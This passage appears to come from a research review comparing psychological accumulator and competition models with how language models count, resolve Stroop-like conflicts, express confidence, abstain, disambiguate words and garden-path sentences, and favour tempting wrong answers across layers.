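Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven language models a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the standard condition, one target appeared 22 times and the other 18 times. A model could solve the task by keeping a single running count, adding 1 for one target and subtracting 1 for the other, and checking the sign at the end. Xue and colleagues estimated how much a letter at each position influenced the model's final preference. A perfect counter would give every position the same weight.

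When the models answered directly, the last few letters dominated. Most earlier letters had little effect, though the first ones had slightly more than those in the middle. In a leaky competing accumulator, a preference for late evidence means that leak exceeds inhibition. If the difference were 0.1 per letter, the first of 40 letters would have only 2% of the last one's weight. But such an accumulator gives each letter more weight than the one before, so it can't explain the small peak at the start, unless some of the seven models averaged together favour early evidence. Alternatively, the models may have accumulated nothing and relied mostly on the letters nearest to the answer.

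Xue and colleagues scored the models' direct answers by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct letter, so lower is better and an even split between the two letters scores 0.69. The models' average was worse than 0.69 in all but the two conditions with the most lopsided counts, which means that they often gave the wrong letter high probability. In a second experiment, the models played ten games in a row and were told after each whether they had been right. Over the ten games, their choices became more concentrated while the correct letter's probability fell, so an error detector based on entropy would have flagged fewer answers as they got worse.

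Written reasoning made the weights nearly uniform. In the examples that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters, wrote down intermediate counts, which served as the accumulator, and then attended to those counts when answering. Nobody looked for a hidden count in the models' internal vectors, so they may also have had one all along that reasoning helped them use. All seven models use at most 12 billion parameters per token, and larger ones may count better without reasoning.

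Guiomar and colleagues found a similar effect of reasoning in the four-button game. Weaker models often gave far too much weight to early or late rounds, and extended reasoning moved them towards weighting rounds equally. The 46 people who finished the experiment found the biased button in about 61% of games, compared with 68% for an optimal player and 25% for guessing. A player can lose by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor sampling by only 3.0.

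In one game played by gpt-oss-20b, the evidence began to favour button A instead of button C around round 11. With high reasoning effort, the model's internal vectors left the region associated with C and settled near A from round 14, while with low effort they stayed near C. The equations that predicted this shift contain no inhibition, although it looks like one candidate overtaking another. In the equations, the buttons affect each other only because their probabilities must sum to 1.

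### Interference from a rival response

In the counting task, neither letter has an advantage at the start, but in the Stroop task the wrong answer does. People see a colour word, such as "RED" printed in blue, and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so practised that the word interferes with naming the colour.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight language models a text version of the Stroop task in which a label states the colour. Accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour matched to 55.5% when they conflicted. For people doing the original task, it fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of the conflict items, about five in six of their errors on those items, while people did so on 4.2%.

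Most of the errors therefore come from one rival answer, as an accumulator model that gives the word a head start would predict. But a language model that misunderstood the instruction and read the word would make the same errors without the colour ever competing as an answer. Some apparent interference does come from ambiguity in the task. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a Stroop test of models that take images as well as text. The prompt was "What color is the word in this image?", which could refer to the ink or to the colour the word names. Accuracy on the ink colour ranged from 24% to 97%, and a more specific prompt raised it to 60% for one model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct.

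Probabilities are more informative than accuracy here because they can show the influence of a competing answer even when the model doesn't choose it. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave familiar words new meanings and measured interference from the old ones in log-probability. It found interference in 70% of cases when the conflict involved antonyms and in 92% when the new meaning was arbitrary. Occasional failures to follow the instruction are unlikely to have affected so many cases. More likely, both meanings usually had some influence, though the same shift would appear if the model represented only the balance between them as a single value.

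Interference is smaller in stronger models. In the nine CogBattery models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by only 4.3 percentage points more than it did in people, and the uncertainty range for that difference included zero. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested closed models on the implicit association test, which compares sorting under pairings that fit a stereotype with sorting under pairings that go against it. On gender and careers, pairings that went against the stereotype lowered sorting accuracy by 8.6 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.7 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had almost no effect on GPT-5.

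Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, treated model size as a counterpart to human processing time. They gave 47 vision-language models 4,410 tasks, including Stroop items, arrows surrounded by misleading arrows, and photographs with false labels (a tennis racket labelled "skateboard"). Conflict reduced average accuracy from 85.2% to 56.7%, and from 63.4% to 29.7% in harder versions that combined two conflicts. On these harder items, small models scored at chance with or without conflict, while larger models scored above chance without conflict and below chance with it.

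When a model scores below chance, something must be pulling it towards the wrong answer, because guessing would produce a score at chance. People show the same dip when they have to respond early to conflict items, where a misleading cue points to the wrong answer. They guess in the first 200 milliseconds, then follow the misleading cue, and after about 400 milliseconds mostly answer correctly. The same pattern would appear if the answers were in a race, the wrong one had a head start, and an experimenter stopped the race at different times.

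A larger model is only a rough analogue of a person given more time, because models of different sizes also differ in what they have learned. A model that has learned to read labels but not to apply a complicated rule would score below chance even without competition between answers. The largest models also did not fully recover on the hard items, whereas people do when given more time. To see whether the right answer overtakes the wrong one, researchers have to follow both through the layers of the same model.

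### Adapting to conflict

People handle a conflict item better when it immediately follows another one. According to the conflict-monitoring theory of Botvinick and colleagues, the brain detects competition between responses on the first item and tightens control for the next. The effect is a more specific test than a drop in accuracy because it seems to require a system that detects competition and reacts to it.

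Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, showed 13 models images of two colour words and asked for both ink colours in order. The two words never shared a colour, so the models could not benefit from repeating one. When the second word conflicted with its ink colour, 12 of the 13 models gave the correct colour a higher probability if the first word had also conflicted with its ink. The exception, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, got every item right, which left little room for improvement.

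Hu then looked for the cause in InternVL 3.5 4B. Using a transcoder, which breaks a layer's activity into many separate features, Hu found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active after a conflicting first word. When Hu set them to zero, the error rate on a conflicting second word rose from 17.5% to 59.2% if the first word matched its ink, and from 2.5% to 20.8% if it did not. The error rate on items without conflict hardly changed.

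The features clearly help the model name the ink colour when the word names a different one, but it is unclear whether they detect competition. They are active in many unrelated contexts and have no clear interpretation. Without them, the model sometimes answered "ink", which is neither of the two colours and suggests that it no longer fully understood the task. Hu gives no results for removing an equally active group of features unrelated to conflict, which would show how much of the damage is specific to removing these features.

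Hu also points out that a first conflict may make the instruction clearer. An image of "RED" in blue ink shows that the word and the ink colour are different things, which an image of "RED" in red ink does not. The model also receives both words in one image before it answers, so it doesn't need to detect a conflict on one trial and adjust on the next. The behavioural effect therefore fits conflict monitoring, but a clearer instruction could also produce it.

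### What the margin measures

Wrong answers should have smaller margins if the margin reflects noisy evidence. A stricter prediction concerns how the margins of right and wrong answers change as questions get easier. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested it with a theory called statistical decision confidence. It assumes that the decision rests on a single number,

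$$d = \Delta + \epsilon$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the evidence and $\epsilon$ is noise. The sign of $d$ determines the choice and its size determines the confidence.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the evidence for the right answer has a strength of 0.5, the decision is wrong 31% of the time, and the average size of $d$ is 1.01 on correct trials and 0.64 on errors. At a strength of 2, only 2% of decisions are wrong. The average size of $d$ rises to 2.06 on correct trials but falls to 0.37 on errors, because noise that outweighs strong evidence usually does so by a small margin. The two averages diverge when plotted against the strength of the evidence, a pattern known as the folded X.

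Since language models give the same scores whenever they see the same input, Kumaran and colleagues varied irrelevant details to stand in for noise. In one task, the model chose which of two patches of visual noise had higher contrast. Many pairs had the same difference in contrast but different random textures. Other tasks compared the sizes of two circles or asked whether a shape was round or angular. The team measured confidence as the margin between the two answers' logits.

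The folded X appeared in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all three tasks. On the contrast task, the margin rose by 8.08 per unit of evidence when the answer was right and fell by 1.11 when it was wrong. The margin also predicted errors among pairs of equal difficulty. The difference in contrast predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the margin with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results, although Gemma 3's margin stayed flat on contrast errors.

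This is strong evidence that the margin can behave like graded evidence. But as Kumaran and colleagues note, one evidence variable is enough to produce the pattern. The two answers need not inhibit each other, or even have separate totals. A drift-diffusion process could produce the same pattern, and so could a race if the difference between its two totals behaved like $d$.

A folded X pattern in the margins doesn't guarantee a useful error signal. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked which of two cities had more people, and it answered correctly on 61.8% of 50,000 pairs. Its margins rose with the population ratio on correct answers and fell with it on errors, which is the folded X that the theory predicts. Yet the margin predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

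The pattern did not hold for more complex images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about computer-generated scenes, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects, while the researchers varied the blur. The margin still helped to predict errors at a given level of blur. But as the images became sharper, the margins on errors stayed roughly flat, and in Qwen's counting task they grew. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this does not refute the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the correct value of $\Delta$ is unknown. The result is still discouraging for error detection, since the models were no less confident in their remaining errors when the images were sharper.

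### Whether confidence controls behaviour

A margin might predict errors without affecting the model's behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by letting models decline to answer. They turned 1,000 short factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first had to answer all of them and got 63.7% right. It then saw the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some might have no correct answer, though they all had one. It abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right.

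Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. When the researchers told it what confidence threshold to use, it abstained much more often than instructed. With a threshold of 46%, it abstained half the time even at 80% confidence.

To test for a causal effect, the team changed the internal vectors of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the vectors from 25 questions that the model had answered with high confidence and subtracted the average of the vectors from 25 low-confidence questions. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. Using a statistical analysis,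 the team attributed 67.1% of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the four answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

The intervention changes behaviour, but the vector may partly encode the choice to abstain instead of a belief about being right, because the researchers defined confidence here as the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining. The opposite movements of the two probabilities are also weak evidence of inhibition, because all five probabilities must sum to 1. Going from the strongest high-confidence push to the strongest low-confidence one cut the share of questions answered from 93% to 33.5%, but raised accuracy on the answered questions only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

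Abstention seems to depend on at least two signals rather than a single output value. After each answer in the first round, the researchers showed the models the question again with that answer and had them rate in words how likely it was to be correct. In all four models tested, this rating helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for output probabilities and question difficulty, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rating resembles the human ability to notice a slip after making it, but nothing in the experiment links it to a rival answer.

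Models do not always act on the confidence reflected in their output probabilities. In another part of CogBattery, models answered two-choice questions and rated their confidence. Among the 41 models with enough usable data, output probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.569 for the models' own ratings. In a separate task, models classified strings of letters and placed a high or low bet on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B bet low every time even though it classified 86.7% of the strings correctly. When Hou and colleagues labelled the two bets with letters and then swapped the labels, most models mainly kept choosing the same letter.

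The abstention results also depended on the prompt. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained at thresholds below 80% when given the instructions written for GPT-4o. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which had abstained on only 4% of questions. So some models use their confidence to decide whether to answer when given a suitable prompt, but a model that answers every question may still have low confidence in many of its answers.

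## How models resolve ambiguous words and sentences

An ambiguous word already has competing meanings, whereas in the Stroop task the experimenter chooses which answers compete. Researchers can also track the word's meaning at its own position in the text, separately from the model's final answer. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) describes a conversation in which a user told Google's Gemini that John was going fishing and had walked over to the bank. The user asked whether there was water there, and Gemini answered yes, since rivers have banks. The user then wrote that John had no cash and asked whether he could make an ATM transaction "at this bank". Gemini answered yes again, because most banks have ATMs.

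Lepori and colleagues propose that the model got the second answer wrong because it worked out the right meaning of "bank" too late to affect the answer. The more obvious explanation is competition, in which both meanings were active and the wrong one was stronger.

### The race-conditions hypothesis

In computing, a race condition occurs when two processes run in parallel but the result is correct only if a particular one finishes first. Suppose a prompt describes John going fishing and arriving at a bank, then ends with a question about whether he can use an ATM there. In the first layers, the vector at "bank" mostly reflects the word itself, and the financial meaning may dominate. Attention heads then bring in information from "fishing", which shifts the vector towards the riverside meaning. Meanwhile, attention heads at the question's tokens are reading the vector at "bank", and in each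 layer they can read only what earlier layers have put there.

Suppose the question's tokens attend to "bank" mostly in layers 12 to 16, but the vector at "bank" doesn't represent the riverside meaning until layer 20. The question's tokens then carry the financial meaning into the answer. Layer 20 can't pass the correction back to earlier layers, and by then the question's tokens have largely stopped attending to "bank".

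In psychology's race models, candidate answers race each other and the first to finish wins, whereas the race here is between two steps of one computation. Both steps have to happen, and the error comes from their order, so the two meanings need never be strong at the same time.

Lepori and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 2 13B. Each item has a cue and two yes/no questions with opposite answers, such as "Is it a geographical feature?" and "Is it a financial institution?" The model must get both right, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Gemma 2 performed at ceiling when the text contained only the cue, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added up to five unrelated sentences. For the internal analyses, they chose the amount and position of this padding that brought accuracy closest to 50%.

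| Dataset | Example of a cue | Question pairs | Gemma 2 accuracy | Llama 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | The speaker holds a fishing rod and sees a bank | 120 | 50% | 51% |
| Facts | Egypt has renamed its capital Beirut | 741 | 49% | 35% |
| Gender | The soldier is somebody's grandmother | 240 | 85% | 58% |

Only the first dataset concerns ambiguity. The other two set the context against a stored fact or a stereotype.

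The researchers blocked attention to chosen sentences in five layers at a time to find out in which layers context matters. Blocking the cue lowered accuracy and blocking the padding raised it, but only in about the first half of the network. Logit-lens readings at the final token began to separate right answers from wrong ones at around layer 20 of 42, close to where blocking stopped having an effect.

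In the same readings, "no" led on average in the first half of the network and "yes" in the second, whether or not the model answered correctly. A change of leader was therefore normal and not in itself a sign of error. For about ten layers after the change, only the size of the lead indicated which answer the model would give.

The researchers also copied the vector of the ambiguous word into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe it. For "spring" in the sense of a water source, the model described a software framework at layer 0, the season at layer 6 and a natural source of water at layer 8. This looks like one meaning replacing another, but the method returns only one description, so it would hide a weaker second meaning. With padding, the right meaning appeared at a later layer. The right meaning was also less likely to appear at any layer on questions that the model got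 wrong, so timing does not explain all of the errors.

The causal evidence comes from patching, which replaces a vector in one run with a vector from elsewhere. Cross-patching takes the ambiguous word's vector from a text without padding and inserts it at the same layer in a run on the padded text. Backpatching uses only the padded text, and inserts the word's vector from the second half of the network into the first half. Both methods raised accuracy on all three datasets, while adding random noise to the vector helped very little. On ambiguous words, backpatching raised accuracy from 50% to more than 80%.

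That figure is a best case, because the researchers tried about 120 combinations of layers for each question pair and counted the pair as solved if any combination worked. No single combination achieved the same gain, and inserting vectors from late layers into the earliest ones often lowered accuracy. The noise control had even more attempts per pair, so the number of attempts alone doesn't explain the result. But the noise was only 1% or 5% of the vector's size, probably a much smaller change than swapping in a vector from another layer. Picking the right combination requires knowing the right answers, so backpatching in this form can't detect or correct errors when the model is in use.

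Backpatching gives the vector extra processing, which might by itself explain the gain in accuracy. To test this, the researchers held the inserted vector fixed through all the layers up to the one it came from, and accuracy rose by about as much as before. This result is the best support for the hypothesis, because it shows that for at least some errors the model had evidently worked out the right meaning, but too late.

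Order of processing fits these errors better than competition between meanings, but an accumulator model could produce the same pattern. If the financial meaning of "bank" has a head start and the question's tokens receive the word's meaning at a fixed time, they will sometimes receive it before the riverside meaning has become the stronger one. The accounts differ on whether the financial meaning suppresses the riverside meaning, and none of the experiments weakened one meaning to see whether the other grew. For error detection, the hypothesis is a reason to check the ambiguous word as well as the answer. The question's tokens may have received one clear but wrong meaning, and the answer will then show no sign of competition.

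### How attention heads learn to separate meanings

The hypothesis depends on attention heads that carry information from a cue to an ambiguous word. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) traced how such heads develop in Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from many stages of training. They compared the vectors for the same noun in pairs of sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and checked whether the distance between the vectors matched people's ratings of how related the two uses are.

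Across 504 pairs, the distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the smallest model (14 million parameters), 52% for a model with 410 million parameters and 60% for one with 6.9 billion, compared with 64% for agreement between people. The ability appeared abruptly, with jumps at steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step training run. At about the same time, two heads in layer 3 of the smallest model began to link the noun to its cue. By the end of training, one of them directed 76% of its attention from words like "lamb" to words like "marinated".

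In these sentences the cue always comes directly before the noun, so a head that only attends to the previous word would produce the same pattern. Rivière and Trott therefore put "kind of" between the cue and the noun in some sentences and used a verb as the cue in others. The heads in the smallest model handled these changes poorly, but several in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the cue. Disabling the heads made both models worse at separating meanings, especially the smaller one.

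Gradual addition of context is enough to explain these results. The heads add information about "marinated" to the vector for "lamb", and no head has to suppress the animal meaning. But the study can't rule out competition either, because the distance between two vectors doesn't show whether the unwanted meaning has disappeared or is only outweighed.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

Whole sentences can mislead in a similar way. Most readers who see "After the politician signed the bill" take the bill to be the thing signed and expect a comma. If the next word is "was", the bill has to be the subject of a new clause. Psychologists call these garden-path sentences and have long used them to debate whether possible readings compete or race.

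Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, asked whether language models represent both readings before the decisive word. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many separate features, as the transcoder did in Hu's study of conflict adaptation. In Pythia-70m, some features responded to grammatical objects and made the comma more likely, while others responded to subjects and made "was" more likely.

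On ambiguous openings, more than half the features for each reading were active on average, so at least some openings must have activated features for both. A separate probe, trained to recover the grammatical relation between two words, gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last, where the probe worked poorly. Hanna and Mueller then turned the subject features up and the object features off, which made the model give "was" a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. They had found the features using a few dozen sentences, but the intervention also worked on a collection of about 15,900.

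The selected features are only part of the mechanism. For openings like "The guitarist knew the song", they reproduced 20% of the model's preference, and for openings like the one about the politician, they produced a preference 3.5 times as strong as the model's. The intervention also changed the features for both readings at once, so it can't show whether support for one reading reduces support for the other.

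How separate two readings of a sentence look inside a model depends partly on the analysis method. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with a new decomposition method designed for structure that unfolds over time, using 50 garden-path sentences written by GPT-5. The paper argues that a model must store all valid parses in the same representation, so certain pairs of words should be about as similar in garden-path sentences as in controls. This was true in the part of the new method that captures what earlier text predicts, but with sparse autoencoders the similarity differed greatly between the two kinds of sentence.

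These findings fit the view that models support several readings at once, to varying degrees, better than the view that readings race and the first to finish displaces the other. The findings don't show whether the readings inhibit each other.

Competition before the decisive word may also reveal little about later errors. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma 2 2B complete garden-path sentences followed by yes/no questions about their meaning. It answered 83% of the questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for the other. But at most 0.2% of the features that mattered for these answers overlapped with those that had represented the two readings. The most influential features promoted "Yes" or "No" in general, and some of them typically responded to phrases such as "Of course". A detector that measured competition between the readings would therefore have measured features that the model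 barely used for its answer.

### Why surprisal underestimates human difficulty

People slow down sharply at the decisive word of a garden-path sentence. Many psychologists predict reading times from surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context, which language models can calculate. For garden-path sentences, the predicted slowdown is far too small. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives figures for sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", in which someone fed the lamb to the girl. People take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the decisive word, "remained", and the two words after it than they do in a version with "who was fed". GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher than in that version. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit is associated with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so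 the predicted slowdown is about 8 milliseconds.

The arithmetic shows why the gap is hard to close. A word's probability is an average over the possible readings $r$:

$$p(w) = \sum_r p(r)\,p(w \mid r)$$

If only the correct reading allows the decisive word, the ambiguity adds $-\log_2 p(r_{\text{correct}})$ bits to the word's surprisal, where $p(r_{\text{correct}})$ is the probability of the correct reading before that word. A probability of one sixteenth adds four bits. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 300 milliseconds would require 150 bits, which corresponds to a probability of $2^{-150}$.

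People may keep fewer readings in mind than language models do, but this does not seem to fully explain how much they slow down. Timkey and colleagues tested the idea with models that build explicit parses, varying the number of parses kept from 1 to 1,000. Keeping only a few increased the predicted slowdown, but it remained far too small. It was still too small when the researchers removed every parse compatible with the correct reading, because the models gave the decisive word too much probability under the wrong reading. Timkey and colleagues conclude that people probably do extra work to reanalyse the sentence, which surprisal does not measure.

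*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) measured how far each new word shifts the probabilities of whole parse trees. This measure correctly ranked three types of garden-path sentence by difficulty, whereas surprisal predicted that the hardest type would be about as difficult as the easiest. Giving more weight to the most likely parses improved the fit, but the measure still underestimated how much readers slow down, and it was no better than other measures at predicting which sentences within a type were hardest.

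In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, however, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 further on human reading times for such sentences. Surprisal from the resulting models captured the slowdown on new sentences, including types of garden path absent from the training. This shows that next-word probabilities can reproduce the human pattern. But the models learned them from the slowdowns that surprisal theory is meant to explain, so it remains unclear whether people's expectations resemble these probabilities.

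None of this refutes competition between interpretations in people. In the competition model of McRae and colleagues, replacing a strongly favored interpretation can take many cycles, which would produce a long delay. Surprisal measures only how improbable a word was, not how much processing it then caused.

A sentence can show little competition between readings before the decisive word and still produce high surprise at that word. If two readings each have a probability of one half, their entropy is 1 bit, and settling on either adds 1 bit of surprisal. If the misleading reading has a probability of 15/16, the entropy is only 0.34 bits, but settling on the correct reading adds 4 bits of surprisal. An error detector that measures competition before the decisive word would therefore flag the evenly balanced sentence and miss the misleading one.

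### Telling ambiguity from ignorance

When a question has two valid readings, a model's candidate answers can compete strongly even though each is correct. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can be answered with 256, counting all levels, or 21, counting only those before the difficulty stops rising. If a model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the margin is zero and the entropy is at its maximum for two answers, but either answer is correct. A model that gives 0.5 each to 256 and 100 has the same margin and entropy but is wrong half the time.

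*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses the Pac-Man question as an example. An error predictor based on the spread of meanings among sampled answers gave a 73.8% risk of error. When the predictor also used an estimate of the question's ambiguity, the predicted risk fell to 0.0%. The ambiguity estimate was not very reliable, however. The Pac-Man question scored 0.53, while a question about the number of lines in a sonnet scored 0.44 even though it has only one answer.

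Questions from different datasets can differ in topic and difficulty as well as ambiguity. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, therefore wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one is too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models and scored how well each measure identified answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal.

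All 16 measures did worse when the models' ignorance was not the only source of uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings among sampled answers, scored 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. The score for the models' stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262 on questions with several valid answers. Goloburda and colleagues found that vague questions and questions with several valid answers cause opposite failures. When a question has several valid answers, the model spreads probability among them even though any of them would be right. A vague question can have the reverse effect if the model picks one reading and answers confidently instead of asking what the user meant.

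One remedy is to compare answers across clarified versions of the question. If $Y$ is the answer and $c$ a clarification of question $x$, the part of the entropy due to ambiguity is

$$H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_c\left[H(Y \mid x, c)\right]$$

When two equally likely readings lead to two different certain answers, the difference is 1 bit minus 0, or 1 bit. When the model guesses evenly between the same two answers under both readings, the difference is 1 minus 1, or 0, although the question is still ambiguous. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, point out that readings can also share an answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. They therefore measured the spread of the clarifications, without generating answers. Methods that use answers were evidently poor at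 detecting ambiguous questions, with an average AUROC of 0.609, and this method was only slightly better, at 0.633.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to predict which questions in AmbigQA, a dataset with human labels for ambiguity, had more than one reading. Classifiers trained on internal vectors from Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, while none of the 12 measures based on outputs exceeded 0.55. The probability gap between the two leading answers, the measure closest to a competition signature, reached 0.54. On TriviaQA, where a language model had supplied the labels, the vectors had no advantage (0.54 to 0.56, against 0.57 for the best output measures). The classifiers' success on AmbigQA may also come more from recognizing types of question that are often ambiguous, such as those that omit a year, than from detecting competition between readings.

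Adding estimated ambiguity to a combination of six uncertainty measures improved error prediction slightly. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the rejection score rose from 0.787 to 0.813. The same method scored 0.778 when it used the ambiguity labels themselves instead of the estimates. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes/no label. The estimate may also contain other information about errors, such as how hard the question is. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tuned their predictors on the same questions they used for the final scores, which may have inflated the gains.

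*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise ambiguity on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, then used them to predict whether models would answer other questions correctly. These probes outperformed an ordinary probe in 8 of 12 settings, while probes trained on models whose knowledge the researchers had deliberately impaired outperformed it in 11. Signs of ambiguity and signs of ignorance inside a model seem to overlap, but probes trained on ignorance predict errors better.

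## Layer-by-layer readings of rival answers

Accumulator models predict that a tempting wrong answer will often lead the correct one at first. Researchers can test this by applying a lens at every layer and tracking the gap between the two. The same readings show when the language model settles on an answer, and settling late might be a sign of error.

### Tempting wrong answers

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for competition inside models using questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is far larger and better known. They compared these with questions that had no tempting wrong answer, such as the capital of France, with Marseille as the alternative to Paris.

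The tests covered 18 language models, three sizes from each of six families, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. They also included two vision models, tested on distorted images.

| Domain | Example of a tempting item | Tempting items | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | Illinois: Springfield or Chicago | 42 | 20 |
| Capitals, recognition | The same, with both cities named in the prompt | 42 | 20 |
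| Animals | Whale: mammal or fish | 6 | 13 |
| Gender | A carpenter who is somebody's grandmother: woman or man | 40 | 40 |
| Syllogisms | An argument whose validity conflicts with common belief: valid or invalid | 48 | 144 |
| Object recognition | Distorted images in 16 categories | none | none |

The distorted images had no paired wrong answers, so they played a part only in a later comparison with human behaviour.

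For the other domains, Hu and colleagues read the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one at every layer $\ell$ with the logit lens:

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{right}) - \log p_\ell(\text{wrong})$$

They derived two measures from this. Change of mind captures how far the model moved away from the wrong answer after favouring it most. If $m$ is the lowest value of $\Delta_\ell$ in any layer and $\Delta_L$ the value in the last layer, then

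$$\mathrm{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \ge 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

Time to decision is the earliest layer from which the right answer stays ahead through the last layer. If there is no such layer, it equals the number of layers.

Suppose a model with four layers has log-odds of -0.5, -2.0, -0.8 and +1.5. The lowest value is -2.0 and the last one is positive, so change of mind is 0 − (−2.0) = 2.0. The right answer is ahead only in layer 4, so time to decision is 4. The table shows this example with three other invented ones.

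| Log-odds in layers 1 to 4 | Final answer | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5, -2.0, -0.8, +1.5 | right | 2.0 | 4 |
| -0.5, -2.0, -0.8, -0.3 | wrong | 1.7 | 4 |
| -0.5, -0.8, -1.5, -2.0 | wrong | 0 | 4 |
| +0.5, +0.8, +1.5, +2.0 | right | 0 | 1 |

Change of mind can be high even when the leading answer never changed, as in the second row. It can also be zero, both for an answer that was right all along and for one that became steadily more wrong. It therefore describes how the model reached an answer but doesn't distinguish right answers from errors.

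In most domains, both measures were higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, as the accumulator models predict, but change of mind did not follow this pattern on the gender and syllogism items. Results for the capitals with a tempting rival varied with model size. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, OLMo 2 13B favoured it in the middle layers but the capital at the end, and Llama 3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout. Across all domains, change of mind was highest in mid-sized models, even on items without a tempting answer, so part of it must have another cause. The largest models settled on the right answer earliest, and a tempting rival delayed them less.

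Hu and colleagues then asked whether the path through the layers predicts how people behave on the same items. They had 56 people type the capitals and 41 choose between the two cities, and used existing data for the other tasks. The data covered accuracy, response time, how often people pressed backspace, and how far they moved the mouse towards the wrong animal category. The baseline regression used four measures from the model's final layer: entropy, the rank and log-probability of the right answer, and the log-odds. Adding a measure of the path improved the prediction in many combinations of model, task and human behaviour. Larger models were not always better at this, and on the animal items they were worse.

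The path therefore contains information about human difficulty that these four final-layer measures miss. But the study predicts human behaviour, not the models' own errors. The same regression could not simply be reused to predict model errors, because the sign of the final log-odds already shows whether the model chose the wrong one of the two answers.

Computing change of mind and time to decision also requires the right answer, so an error detector would have to use the model's own answer instead. Time to decision would then become the commitment layer, and change of mind would become the largest lead the rival ever held. But in the second and third rows of the table, the wrong answer leads from the first layer to the last, so the adapted measures would show no competition even though both answers are errors.

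### Whether the early lead is real

The wrong city may lead in early layers because its name is a more common word. In the tempting items about capitals, the wrong answer is the largest city, so its name is probably more common than the capital's. In the other items, the right answer is probably the more common word. If early layers favour common words in general, the wrong answer will lead in the tempting items and the right answer in the others, whatever the question.

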